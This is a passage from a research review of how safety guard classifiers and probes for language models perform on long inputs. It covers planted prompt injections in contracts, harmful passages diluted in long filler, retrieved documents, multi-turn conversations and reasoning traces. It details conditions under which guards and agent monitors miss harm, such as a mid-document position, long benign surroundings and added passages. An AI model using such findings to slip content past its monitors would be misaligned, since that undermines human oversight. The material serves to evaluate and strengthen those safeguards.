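The number of windows can't explain every difference in the table. CUAD contracts filled 21 windows on average and the proprietary ones 14.7, so the formula predicts more false alarms on CUAD if the rate per window is the same. But ProtectAI v2 and Prompt Guard 1 raised fewer false alarms on CUAD, so something about the proprietary contracts must have triggered them more often. Heimann and colleagues suspected damage from PDF conversion, such as stray spaces inside words, but it explained only about 3% of the variation in scores.

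Heimann and colleagues also inserted the same 14 passages, some hostile and some harmless, into 60 contracts from each collection. With ProtectAI v2, the choice of contract explained 97.6% of the variation in scores on the proprietary set, and the choice of passage explained almost none. This is partly because a contract's score is the highest score of any of its windows, so an added passage changes the result only if it scores higher than everything else in the contract. If a contract already contains a high-scoring clause, the guard will flag it whether or not someone has planted an instruction. Heimann and colleagues warn that parties with longer or more heavily formatted contracts could receive worse service for reasons unrelated to risk.

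### Prompted language models on the same windows

Heimann and colleagues also gave written instructions for the task to two general models from Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. These models could have read most of the contracts whole, but they received the same 512-token windows as the nine guards, so any advantage came from judging each window better, not from seeing more of the contract at once.

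Haiku's false positive rate was 1.67% on the proprietary contracts and 5% on CUAD, while Opus had no false positives on either. Haiku's rates match one and three contracts out of 60, the size of the samples used for the planted instructions. The study presents them as covering all 683 proprietary and 510 CUAD contracts, but neither rate gives a whole number of contracts out of those totals. If the Opus results also come from 60 contracts per collection, its true false positive rate on either could be as high as about 5%. The evidence that the prompted models detect more is stronger, because Opus scored every contract with a planted instruction higher than the clean version of the same contract.

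Haiku also raised false alarms that tests on clean contracts had not revealed. It flagged at least 80% of the contracts when the researchers added a harmless instruction asking AI reviewers to include the agreement's date in their answers. Opus did not flag the instruction. Such instructions may become common as more companies use AI to review contracts.

The two models can also work in sequence, with Opus checking only what Haiku has flagged. On the sample of 60 proprietary contracts, this removed Haiku's false alarms, including those on the harmless instruction, without reducing detection. It cost less than a sixth as much as using Opus for everything. The second check lets an operator keep flagging on a single suspicious window, but clean documents must be common enough that the larger model rarely has to run.

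### How the splitting and combining rules change the result

Some guards give different verdicts on clean text depending only on how much of it they receive. Heimann and colleagues chose 300 starting points in the middle of contracts and scored fragments of 24 different lengths from each. The deepset and DistilBERT guards flagged nearly everything once a fragment reached 16 to 24 tokens, which is shorter than most contract sentences. Prompt Guard 1's flag rate instead fell by 37.3 percentage points between 64 and 96 tokens. TestSavant's rate was about the same at every length, and most of the other guards flagged almost nothing at any length.

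Splitting a contract into 512-token windows usually leaves a shorter piece at the end. When that piece was less than half a window, Heimann and colleagues divided the text of the last two pieces evenly, so Prompt Guard 1 received few very short pieces. A program without this step would leave a final piece of perhaps 40 tokens, and Prompt Guard 1 would raise more false alarms.

The tokenizer also affects how many windows a text fills. The 683 proprietary contracts filled 10,054 windows with one tokenizer and 12,185 with another. With the second tokenizer, the guard has 21% more chances to raise a false alarm on the same contracts.

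Segment length involves a similar trade-off. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of planted instructions on research papers, résumés, emails and code. It split each document into segments, varied their length, and flagged the document if any segment looked suspicious. Shorter segments raised more false alarms but missed fewer planted instructions. None of the detectors reached a good balance at any length.

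An operator can also require two flagged windows instead of one before flagging a document. With 40 independent windows and a 1% false positive rate per window, this would reduce the false positive rate for whole documents from 33% to 6%. But the guard would then miss a harmful passage that only one window contains. Overlap between windows makes such a miss less likely, but it also makes false alarms come in pairs, so the reduction would be smaller than calculated here.

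Averaging scores isn't always safer than taking the highest. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) studied probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. Probes that combined tokens by a weighted average raised too many alarms on long inputs, so the researchers replaced the average with the highest token score. In another design, they averaged the scores over each short run of tokens and took the highest of those averages, so that one stray token couldn't decide the verdict.

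Results for the same guard can differ widely between studies. In the contract study, the two versions of Prompt Guard 2 flagged between 0% and 1% of clean documents. Liu and colleagues report that Prompt Guard 2 flagged between 46% and 100% of clean real documents, depending on the document type. The studies used different documents and probably also processed them differently. In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues appear to have given each detector the whole document at once, and most of these documents were far longer than Prompt Guard 2's 512-token window. Some software would cut such an input to its first 512 tokens, and other software would run the model on much longer text than it was designed for.

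The rule for handling long inputs is part of the classifier being tested. A false positive rate on long documents applies only to one combination of model, tokenizer, window, stride, threshold and rule for combining chunk scores. A company that downloads a guard model and splits documents with its own code has a different classifier from the one in the published test, so it needs to measure the error rates again.

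## Harmful passages inside long safe text: how detection falls and why

A guard can miss a harmful passage even when it processes the whole text. As the safe text around the passage grows, the passage makes up a smaller share of the input, which is called dilution. A 60-word request makes up 23% of a 256-word text but only 0.2% of a 32,768-word text. The request is equally harmful in both, so a reliable guard would flag both.

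### Planting short passages in encyclopedia text

The LongGuard study by Chen and colleagues is the most detailed test of dilution. They took short items with known labels from 17 public benchmarks, including ToxicChat, XSTest and BeaverTails, and inserted each into filtered Wikipedia text. The total length ranged from 256 to 32,768 words, doubling at each step. The item appeared at the start, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, or at the end. Each text had two versions with the item in the same place, one with randomly chosen filler and one with filler on a similar subject.

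The test had 2,200 unsafe texts and 1,600 safe ones at each length. Chen and colleagues sampled the benchmarks separately for each length, so the items at different lengths are similar but not identical. With samples this large, that should make little difference. The table shows unsafe recall, in percent, for some of the guards.

| Guard | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
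| WildGuard | 86.36 | 76.32 | 13.73 | 2.27 | 0.09 |
| ShieldGemma | 41.45 | 21.55 | 6.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.14 | 37.73 | 25.86 | 15.68 | 14.50 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.50 | 25.05 | 9.09 | 6.95 | 7.27 |
| NemotronGuard V2 | 64.41 | 47.27 | 17.09 | 21.68 | 25.09 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict mode | 87.86 | 84.55 | 79.95 | 62.82 | 33.45 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose mode | 56.50 | 44.45 | 39.27 | 31.14 | 10.32 |
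| PolyGuard | 91.86 | 89.23 | 86.95 | 74.41 | 50.32 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 83.73 | 81.59 | 81.27 | 78.59 | 68.91 |

WildGuard flagged 1,900 of the 2,200 unsafe texts at 256 words but only two at 32,768 words. Across the 15 rows of the full results, recall fell by an average of 50.12 percentage points. These rows cover 13 models, because two Qwen guards appear in both strict and loose modes. Counting each model once, with the Qwen guards in strict mode, average recall fell from 76.04% to 25.10%.

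Recall did not always fall as the text got longer. NVIDIA's NemotronGuard V2 had its lowest recall at 4,096 words and then recovered slightly. Recall also rose a little at the longest length for Llama Guard 4 and NemotronGuard V3.

The most robust guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, is also the largest, with 20 billion parameters, and it reasons before it answers. Reasoning alone can't explain its advantage, because another reasoning guard, GuardReasoner, fell from 88% to 45%, and a small NVIDIA reasoning guard fell from 77% to 15%.

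False alarms changed little as detection fell. The share of safe texts that the guards passed changed by only 1.3 points on average, and it rose in 11 of the 15 rows. In the other four, the guards often returned invalid verdicts on the longest texts, and Chen and colleagues counted those verdicts as errors. An operator who tracked only complaints about blocked content might conclude that a guard works better on long documents.

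Part of the lost recall may therefore come from using a threshold that is too high for long texts. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard's false positive rate fell from about 15% to 5% as its recall fell from 88% to 33%. A lower threshold for long texts would therefore catch some of the missed harm, but Chen and colleagues did not measure how much.

### Where the passage sits and what surrounds it

When the guards checked user prompts, they found harmful items more often at either end of the text than in the middle. The difference was about 7 points at 256 words and 31 points at 16,384. When the length doubled to 32,768 words, recall at the end fell from 55% to 31%, and the end lost much of its advantage over the middle.

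In responses, guards detected harmful passages best at the beginning, at every length. Chen and colleagues suggest that guards check both ends of a user's message for a request, but classify an answer mainly by how it starts. If so, an answer that becomes harmful halfway through is particularly hard to detect.

Filler on a similar subject made harmful items slightly easier to detect than random filler did, by 1.7 to 4.5 points. The difference was two to three times as large for responses as for prompts. Text about a risky subject may make a guard more likely to flag what follows. The effect is much too small to offset a 50-point fall in detection.

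### Separating dilution from length

In the main test, the harmful item makes up a smaller share of longer texts, so either the length or the smaller share could cause the lower recall. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues built control texts by repeating each harmful item, with no safe filler, until the text was as long as the original.

Average recall on the control texts fell 17.91 points, from 85.41% to 67.50%, compared with a fall of 50.94 points in the main test. Length alone can therefore reduce recall, perhaps because some texts exceed the length a model can handle. But the other 33 points of the main test's fall appear only when safe text surrounds the harmful item.

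The split between 18 and 33 points is a rough estimate, because the control changes more than the share of harmful text. It puts copies of the item at the start, in the middle and at the end, which removes the disadvantage of a middle position, so some of the 33 points may come from the item's position. Repetition also gives a guard many chances to recognize the same request, which could hide some of the effect of length.

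Another way to isolate the effect of the harmful share is to vary it while holding length fixed. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) did this in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*. They tested Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, three general models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model received a numbered list of unrelated sentences, mostly from social media and Wikipedia discussions, and had to return the numbers of the harmful ones. Harmful sentences made up 1% to 50% of the text, although the main experiments started at 5%. The lists ran from 600 to 6,000 tokens, and each setting had 128 trials with different sentences.

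At a fixed length, the models found a larger proportion of the harmful sentences when there were more of them. When Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of harmful sentences constant and added harmless ones, both recall and precision fell. Together with the LongGuard control, these results are good evidence that the harmful share of a text affects detection independently of its length.

Overall performance, measured by macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless sentences), was highest when about a quarter of the text was harmful. Above that share, recall kept rising, but the models wrongly flagged more harmless sentences.

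When given a list of sentences, the models also estimated the number of harmful ones quite well but often flagged the wrong ones. They flagged far too many when given one sentence at a time. For example, Llama 3 flagged 71% of the single sentences from a hate speech collection in which 38% were hateful, but came much closer to the true proportion when the sentences were in a list. This may be because a model judges each sentence partly by comparison with its neighbours, so a mild insult seems more serious among polite remarks than among worse insults. The experiments did not test this explanation directly.

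### From attention to verdict

Chen and colleagues examined the internal workings of six guards, including Llama Guard 3, PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, to trace how dilution changes a verdict. A language model contains hundreds of attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it by assigning weights that add up to 1. The weights at the last token of the filled template matter most for the verdict, because the guard computes its logits there.

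Added text can weaken the signal from a harmful passage by reducing the passage's share of a head's total weight, even if each harmful word still gets the same weight relative to a word of filler. Suppose a head gives each word of a 60-word harmful passage ten times as much weight as a word of filler. In a 256-word text, the passage receives 600/(600 + 196), or 75% of the weight. In a 32,768-word text, it receives 600/(600 + 32,708), or 1.8%.

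The real guards lost less than this. Their average attention on the harmful item fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 from the shortest texts to the longest, while attention on the filler rose. On the control texts, attention on the harmful words was higher at 32,768 words than at 256.

The margin between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits fell along with attention. All six guards had a lower average margin on the longest texts, and for several of them the margin fell below zero on many unsafe texts, which changed the verdict to "safe". The margin did not fall consistently on the control texts. The 17.91-point fall in recall on the control set is an average over all 13 models, so much of it probably came from guards outside this group of six.

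Chen and colleagues then checked whether length alone explains why attention, margin and recall move together. They used 48 data points, one for each of six guards at each of eight lengths. After they controlled for length, the correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin and 0.83 between margin and recall. The 48 points are not independent, because each guard contributed eight of them. Chen and colleagues say the result is consistent with a causal chain but does not prove one.

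Two interventions give stronger evidence. In one, researchers hid parts of texts of 8,192 words or more from the guards. Recall rose from 47.8% with the full text visible to 70.2% with only the harmful item visible. When the guards saw an equal amount of filler instead, they flagged 24.0% of the texts. Recall therefore improved because the harmful item remained visible, not just because the input was shorter.

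If a guard flags 24.0% of texts because of the filler alone, some of its correct "unsafe" verdicts on full texts probably have nothing to do with the harmful item.

The other intervention increased attention on the harmful item in selected heads. Attention on the item is concentrated, with 5% of heads providing between 28% and 52% of it. Chen and colleagues ranked heads by how much attention they gave each harmful token relative to each filler token, and chose those that ranked highly at every length. Multiplying these heads' attention to the item by 8 raised recall by 6.4 points, while the same change in randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. The selected heads therefore influence the verdict, but most of the loss in recall remains unexplained.

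Most of these heads were already present in the general models the guards were built from, and safety training strengthened them. Chen and colleagues compared each guard with its original model and found that mostly the same heads focused on the harmful item in both.

The training data may help explain why this strengthening does not carry over to long texts. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) examined 144,721 unsafe responses they had generated to train a guard and found that only 2.2% contained any safe text before the harm began. Training on such data does little to teach a guard to detect harm that follows a safe opening. Lenin and colleagues added a second set of training data in which 51% of the unsafe responses began safely, and average F1 on six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6. They did not test whether the change helps with long documents, and the new data also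 differed in other ways.

### Splitting the text or sharpening attention

Chen and colleagues tested two remedies that require no further training. The simpler one, chunking without overlap, splits the text into separate pieces and flags the whole text if the guard flags any of them. A 60-word request that makes up 0.2% of a long document can then make up 47% of a 128-word piece.

On 32,768-word inputs, chunking raised the six guards' average F1 from 40.2 to 78.1 with 256-word pieces, the best size at that length. Pieces of 128 words worked best for most of the shorter input lengths. On 256-word inputs, the guards did slightly better without chunking.

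The other remedy, attention-head sharpening, changes the calculation inside the selected heads. A head first gives each token j a raw score s_j and then converts the scores into weights. Sharpening divides every score by a number τ (tau) between 0 and 1 before the conversion:

weight of token j = exp(s_j/τ) / Σ exp(s_i/τ), with the sum over all tokens i.

Dividing by τ raises the ratio between any two weights to the power 1/τ. With τ = 0.5, a token that received three times as much weight as another now receives nine times as much. This doesn't require locating the harm first, because the selected heads already give more weight to harmful tokens. With the best fixed setting, F1 at 32,768 words rose from 40.2 to 56.2, a much smaller gain than chunking gave.

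Since the best settings depend on length, Chen and colleagues built a procedure to choose them. It first runs the guard normally and accepts the verdict if it is "unsafe". Otherwise, it looks up the best setting for the text's length and type (prompt or response) and runs the guard again with it. They chose the settings on 70% of the harmful and harmless items and tested them on the rest.

They also applied the same settings to four other test sets, two of which contain only deliberate attacks. Averaged over all five sets, the main score (F1, or recall on the attack sets) was 61.8 without a remedy, 74.3 with sharpening and 83.6 with chunking. Chunking with one fixed piece size for every input scored 82.2, so most operators could ignore the lookup table.

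The gain from chunking varied widely between guards. Chunking improved NemotronGuard V3 by 40 points, Llama Guard 3 by 26 and Qwen3Guard by less than 2, but it did not improve PolyGuard. Guards that were already better at handling long text had less room to improve.

Both remedies increased false alarms on safe inputs. On the held-out Wikipedia texts, the average false positive rate rose from 16.9% to 21.9% with sharpening and 29.4% with chunking. Small chunks were the worst, and 64-word chunks at the longest text length led to false alarms on 75% of safe texts. More than half of the test texts are unsafe, so F1 can improve even when far more safe texts trigger an alarm. In a system where harm is rare, the same increase in false alarms could make the guard unusable.

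False positives fell on some of the other test sets, even though the procedure never withdraws a flag. This is probably because the second run replaced some invalid verdicts, which had counted as false positives, with valid "safe" ones.

Chunking multiplied the number of tokens processed by 1.4 at 256 words and by 2.9 at 32,768 words. Sharpening required between 1.5 and 1.8 times the original processing. It also requires access to the model's internals, so a company that uses a guard through an online service can't apply it, whereas chunking works with almost any guard.

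Flagging a document because of one suspicious piece ignores how the pieces relate. A passage that describes a fraud scheme may be followed by an explanation of how to report it. In *RST-Guarder*, Zhang and Wan (2026) use rhetorical structure theory, which describes how each part of a text supports, explains or contrasts with another. Their method divides a long response into segments, gets a safety score for each from an existing guard, and combines the scores according to the relations between segments. They report better detection on long responses across several guards and significantly fewer false positives, whereas simple chunking improved detection only with more false alarms on the Wikipedia texts. Zhang and Wan's method needs a program that identifies the relations correctly, which may be difficult in a log file or a badly converted contract.

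### Are planted passages a fair test?

In the LongGuard test, a harmful request may appear between two encyclopedia paragraphs about medieval history. Real documents rarely change subject so abruptly. The sudden change could make the request easier to detect, or the surrounding text could make the whole input seem harmless, so the setup could bias the results in either direction.

Chen and colleagues partly answered this objection by replacing the English Wikipedia text with real chatbot conversations, source code or Chinese Wikipedia text. The table shows the average unsafe recall of the same six guards, in percent.

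| Filler | 256 words | 2,048 | 8,192 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations | 68.7 | 44.0 | 30.3 | 27.3 |
| Source code | 83.7 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 49.0 |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7 | 51.0 | 44.3 | 38.7 |

Recall fell by 33 to 41 points, so the decline isn't specific to English encyclopedia text. Chunking and sharpening improved average F1 with all three fillers. There were only about 50 unsafe items for each filler and length, so small differences between the rows may be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the large decline within each row.

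These tests still use planted items that are complete and self-contained. They don't include harm that builds over many pages, or a sentence that is dangerous only in combination with an earlier one. Splitting the text could make such cases harder to detect, because no single piece would contain all the evidence. The tests also don't show how often harmful passages in real documents are as short and isolated as the planted ones.

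In *AprielGuard*, Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues (2025) used more coherent material. They wrote harmful content into incident reports, conversations and other long documents while trying to keep each text consistent. The content might appear in a case description, a comment thread or the middle of a dialogue. Their 8-billion-parameter guard, trained on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, caught 96% of the unsafe documents with a false positive rate of 1%.

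This is much better than most of the LongGuard results, and training on long inputs may be the reason. But the test had only 282 documents, the guard's developers created it, and they ran no other guard on it. They also gave no results for the same harmful content in short texts, so we can't tell how much recall the guard lost to dilution. When the guard wrote out its reasoning first, recall dropped to 78%.

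### Prompts that are long to begin with

Ronchetti tested kNNGuard on prompts from Aegis 2.0 that were already long, rather than planting harmful passages in safe text. The guard represents each of its 100 stored examples by a language model's internal activity at the last token, and it scores a new prompt from the labels of the 13 most similar examples. With two 4-billion-parameter models, its average AUROC was 0.742 on prompts of up to 256 tokens and 0.554, close to chance, on prompts of more than 1,000.

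Dilution can't be the main reason, because most of these prompts dealt with the harmful subject throughout. Ronchetti's first explanation is that a model's internal activity changes with length, whatever the content. All the stored examples were short, so a long prompt didn't closely resemble any of them. On another dataset, the average activity for acceptable short inputs had a similarity of 0.84 to the average for the acceptable stored examples (1 would be identical). For long inputs, the similarity was 0.26 with the Qwen model.

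Using a second set of 100 longer examples for every prompt above 256 tokens raised the AUROC on long prompts to 0.722 without adding delay. A single set of 100 short and long examples reached only 0.672 and made the guard slightly worse on short prompts.

Ronchetti then scored the long prompts at every 256th token instead of only at the end, and averaged the two highest scores. That raised the AUROC to 0.828. Ronchetti attributes the gain to reduced dilution, but the harm ran through the whole prompt, so taking several readings instead of one may also have helped.

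The full guard combines this score with one from its sentence encoder. With the second set of examples, its AUROC on long prompts rose from 0.721 to 0.886, above its AUROC of about 0.78 on short prompts, so long prompts are not always harder to classify. However, some of the long test prompts came from the same part of Aegis 2.0 as the stored examples, so the repair may look more effective than it would be on new material.

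The repairs hardly helped on HaluBench, where the guard has to decide whether a long passage supports an answer. AUROC rose from 0.556 to 0.607 with the longer examples and fell back to 0.562 with the extra readings.

### When a classifier averages over the text

Dilution has its simplest form in a probe that scores every token and averages the results. Suppose k harmful tokens score a, and the other tokens in an input of n tokens score b. The average is

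b + (k/n)(a − b).

The harmful tokens raise the average in proportion to their share of the input. In an input of 1,000 tokens, 100 harmful tokens raise the average by a tenth of the difference between a and b. In an input of a million tokens, they raise it by a ten-thousandth of that difference.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* compared several probes and general models on requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained the probes on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests that came with large amounts of source code. Harmless long prompts, built in a similar way, averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

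| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with a simple average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Probe with a weighted average | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0% |
| Same weighted probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Probe using the highest average over 10 tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with instructions | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.2% |
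| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The simple average failed almost completely, as expected from its formula. A weighted average can in principle give more weight to harmful tokens, but it also missed most long attacks. The paper's text describes the weighted average's weakness as too many alarms on long inputs, yet at the chosen threshold it raised no alarms on the harmless long prompts.

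Training the weighted probe on long prompts fixed most of the problem, so the design could handle them, but this took 22 times the resources of training on short prompts. Taking the highest average over any 10 neighbouring tokens worked nearly as well without long-prompt training, because the rest of the input can't lower the score of a harmful stretch.

Gemini 2.5 Flash missed slightly fewer long attacks than short ones, while the smaller Flash-Lite missed more than half of the long ones. This fits the LongGuard result for gpt-oss-safeguard and suggests that dilution affects capable general models less than small guards. But the harmful requests were at the beginning, at the end, or just before the last block of code, which may have made them easier to detect, since the guards in LongGuard also did best near the beginning and end of the text. General models that monitor coding agents do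 miss more dangerous actions when these occur within transcripts far longer than 32,000 words.

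## Retrieved documents, conversation history, reasoning traces and partial responses

Researchers chose the safe text in the dilution tests, but in deployment the application adds it. A search feature puts documents before the user's question, a chatbot resends the whole conversation with each new message, and a reasoning model writes pages of notes before it answers. A guard may do worse on these inputs because they are longer, because its training data contained little text of that kind, or because nobody has specified which part it should judge. The remedy depends on the cause, since chunking can help with length but doesn't specify what the guard should judge.

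### Adding encyclopedia passages to a harmful question

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection for passages related to the user's question and pastes them into the main model's prompt. A guard that checks the prompt after that step receives a user message that is mostly text the user didn't write.

She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Unsafe?*, tested how retrieved documents affect guards' verdicts. They collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks, nearly half of them from one benchmark. For each query, a keyword search picked the five best matches from about 28 million Wikipedia passages, each at least 1,000 characters long. The prompt contained a short instruction, the passages and then the question. Five guards judged every query with and without the added material. Three were versions of Llama Guard, and two were OpenAI's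 general gpt-oss models, which received Llama Guard's instructions.

The main measure was the flip rate, the share of queries for which g(x) ≠ g(x′), where g(x) is the guard's verdict on the query alone and g(x′) is its verdict on the same query with documents.

On average, the guards changed their verdict on 10.9% of the queries. The rate ranged from 3% to 24%, and Llama Guard 4, the newest of the three Llama guards, had the highest. The share of harmful queries that the guards missed rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points. Because every query was harmful, these two averages imply that about 9.1% of verdicts changed from "unsafe" to "safe", which is an error, and about 1.8% changed from "safe" to "unsafe", which is a correction.

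In the test on responses, eight language models answered the queries with the documents in context, producing 54,179 responses. Each guard judged every response twice, once after the question alone and once after the question with its documents. Between 5% and 15% of verdicts changed, with an average of 8.4%. The guards' stability ranking also differed from their ranking on queries. The smaller gpt-oss model was the second most stable guard on queries and the least stable on responses, so an operator who uses one guard for both jobs needs to test it on both.

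### What a flip rate leaves out

A flip rate is easy to measure because an operator can calculate it from unlabelled logs. Without labels, though, it doesn't show which of the two verdicts was right, and a guard that passes everything has a flip rate of zero. The test on responses had no labels, so there is no way to tell how many of the flips were errors.

The measure also assumes that adding documents doesn't change the correct verdict. She and colleagues argue that a general-purpose guard should judge the request or the answer regardless of what the documents contain. That is reasonable when an encyclopedia passage accompanies a plainly harmful question, but less clearly so for responses, because an answer based on documents may be easier to judge alongside them. Some flips may also reflect a guard's general instability. The study did not test whether a trivial edit, such as an extra line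 break, would change some of the same verdicts.

### Why the first document does most of the damage

The researchers repeated the test with one, three, five, eight and ten passages. A single passage already caused most of the flips. On responses, the smaller gpt-oss model's flip rate was 12.4% with one passage and peaked at 15.5% with eight, while the other guards' rates rose by only 0.7 to 1.5 points as passages were added. On queries, Llama Guard 4 was the most sensitive to the number of passages, which had little effect on three of the five guards.

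Length therefore can't be the main cause. The first passage puts the question at the end of a document, below an instruction to answer from the sources, whereas later passages mostly add more text. The first passage also causes most of the dilution. A 15-word question is all of the original input, about 8% of an input with one short passage, and about 1% of an input with ten. The study didn't test the instruction without documents, so the wording around the question may have caused some of the damage.

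Chen and colleagues found much larger losses at similar lengths when they planted harmful items in Wikipedia text. Position may explain part of the difference, because the question came last in the retrieval prompts, and guards miss harmful content most often when it is in the middle.

The relevance of the passages had a small and inconsistent effect. On queries, random Wikipedia passages caused fewer flips than relevant ones for three guards, but more for Llama Guard 4 and slightly more for Llama Guard 2. On responses, the flip rate was 1.4 to 2.6 points lower with random passages than with relevant ones for every guard except the larger gpt-oss model.

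Guards also changed their verdicts on safe queries, with an average flip rate of about 14% on 1,569 harmless questions. These questions came from XSTest and a similar collection, both designed to provoke false alarms, so the rate for everyday questions is probably lower. Llama Guard 4, the least stable guard on harmful queries, was the most stable on safe ones. This would happen if added documents made it more likely to answer "safe" whatever the question.

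Unclear instructions about which text to assess probably contribute as well. Llama Guard's template asks for an assessment of "ONLY THE LAST" user message, and in this test that message included the documents. She et al. rewrote the instruction to tell the guards to ignore retrieved passages, and flip rates fell slightly for three guards on queries and for all five on responses. Giving the larger gpt-oss model more room to reason lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on queries and 1.5 on responses. The smaller model used up its token limit while reasoning in about 20% of cases and returned no verdict.

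### Conversations in which no single message is unsafe

Earlier messages, unlike encyclopedia passages, should often change the verdict. *DailySafe* (2026) gives the example of a driver asking about a garage with 2.10 metres of clearance. The final request is the same in both versions, but an earlier message gives the vehicle's height as either 2.26 or 2.00 metres. Across 60 such pairs, four general models went along with the plan in 3% to 17% of trials when the danger was present and in 71% to 85% when it was absent. The experiment tested assistants, not guards, but it shows why a high flip rate isn't always a fault, since a guard that gave the same verdict on both versions of each pair would be wrong in half the cases.

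A harder case is a conversation that becomes harmful without containing any harmful message. For example, a user might collect facts about a stranger that are trivial one by one but together reveal where that person lives. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define such cases by three conditions:

- The conversation as a whole violates the policy.
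- The risk score of every turn, judged alone, is below a threshold τ.
- A scorer that also reads the earlier turns gives at least one turn a score of θ or more.

Under this definition, whether a conversation qualifies depends partly on the scorer. More conversations would qualify with a weak single-turn guard because it misses more harmful messages.

Differences in conversation length can distort these tests. Mishra and colleagues found that in CoSafe, an existing collection, every unsafe conversation had three user turns and every safe one had a single turn. A program that only counted turns would get a perfect AUROC of 1. They built a new benchmark in which every conversation has eight turns and each unsafe one is paired with a harmless one on the same topic. The new benchmark was easy, with small versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard both scoring close to 1 on its machine-written conversations.

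On 972 conversations written by people, all with three user turns, Qwen3Guard had an AUROC of 0.997 and Llama Guard 3 only 0.695. The number of turns was the same in every conversation, so it can't explain Llama Guard's low score. Qwen3Guard's score may overstate how well it detects unsafe content. The unsafe conversations came from a collection of deliberate attacks and the safe ones from ShareGPT, so a guard could tell them apart by subject and style.

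Other results show the same spread between guards. In *PsychoPass* (2026), Llama Guard 4 caught 24% of harmful conversations shortened to six turns, and 16% when the last of those turns was removed. It may have missed some because the shortened conversation could end before the harm appeared. *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) further trained three guards on 779 long conversations and tested them on others of about 3,000 tokens. Average recall was 99% for NVIDIA's Nemotron guard, 75% for Llama Guard 3 and 55% for Qwen3Guard. Recall doesn't measure how many safe conversations each guard flagged.

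Kim also trained versions of the guards on a condensed format that kept only the user's messages, about 175 tokens in total. If length were the main problem, shorter inputs should have helped. Qwen3Guard's recall rose to 94% when the messages appeared as a list with hyphens, but fell to 34% when the list was numbered. Llama Guard's recall fell to about 24% with either list.

Adding just the assistant's reply can also make a classifier miss more unsafe requests. Kang and colleagues found that guards usually did better on conversations, but they report an exception for a filter called LLM Guard. In three of their comparisons, it caught 40% to 47% of unsafe requests when it saw only the requests, but 20% to 32% when it also saw the replies.

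Much of the difficulty with conversations comes from what the guard is told to judge. A guard told to assess only the last message is following its instructions when it passes a harmless final message in a harmful conversation. *TRACE* (2026), a study of harmful conversations, therefore rewrote Llama Guard 3's instructions to say that a harmless-looking message is unsafe if the conversation is moving towards harm.

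Even then, one label for the whole conversation doesn't show when the guard should have stepped in. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, define that point as the earliest turn at which the assistant's reply would give the user enough to cause harm. Their dataset marks that turn and includes similar but harmless conversations. *Conf-Guard* (2026) likewise counts stopping too early (overcautious) and stopping too late (unsafe) as separate errors. A guard that flags every sensitive conversation at its first message would do well on conversation-level recall but badly on a test of timing.

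### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. It may contain harmful details even when the answer is a refusal. For example, a model asked how to get a banned item past airport security might list several methods in its trace and then refuse.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this problem. It is also called *TRACE* but is unrelated to the study of conversations above. They gave 1,993 English and Chinese prompts to four reasoning models, two of which had been modified to rarely refuse. After removing incomplete outputs, they had 5,000 sets of prompt, trace and final answer. Three other language models labelled each part by majority vote and quoted evidence for their labels. People reviewed a label only when none of the majority's quotations matched the text.

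The table shows F1 scores in percent for some of the 18 guards tested, with the average for all 18 in the last row.

| Guard | Prompt | Reasoning trace | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8 billion parameters | 88.27 | 84.26 | 86.11 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 88.43 | 75.73 | 83.64 |
| WildGuard | 86.37 | 59.63 | 69.86 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.52 | 50.73 | 62.92 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 70.45 | 63.67 | 63.40 |
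| Average of 18 guards | 75.75 | 66.31 | 70.53 |

Part of the gap between prompts and traces arises because F1 depends on the share of unsafe items. About 57% of the prompts were unsafe, compared with 46% of the traces. A guard with 80% recall and a 15% false positive rate would have an F1 of about 84 on the prompts and 81 on the traces, with no change in its accuracy on either class. Final answers are a fairer comparison for the traces because 45% of them were unsafe. The average gap between final answers and traces is 4.2 points, and for WildGuard it is 10.

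Llama Guard 2 and Google's ShieldGemma models erred mostly by flagging safe content, while WildGuard and Llama Guard 4 erred mostly by missing harmful content. Even YuFeng-XGuard, the best guard on traces, missed 14% of the unsafe traces and flagged 16% of the safe ones.

Wu and colleagues did not compare short traces with long ones, so the effect of length is unknown. The kind of text is a likely cause, since developers trained most of these guards on prompts and finished answers. A trace often repeats the harmful request, considers ways to meet it and then rejects them, which an answer rarely does. The correct label is also less clear for a trace. People can reasonably disagree about whether a trace that describes a danger in order to refuse is itself unsafe, and this may depend on whether users can read it. The labelling models also saw the prompt, trace and answer together, while a guard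 judging a trace did not see the answer.

### Judging a response before it is finished

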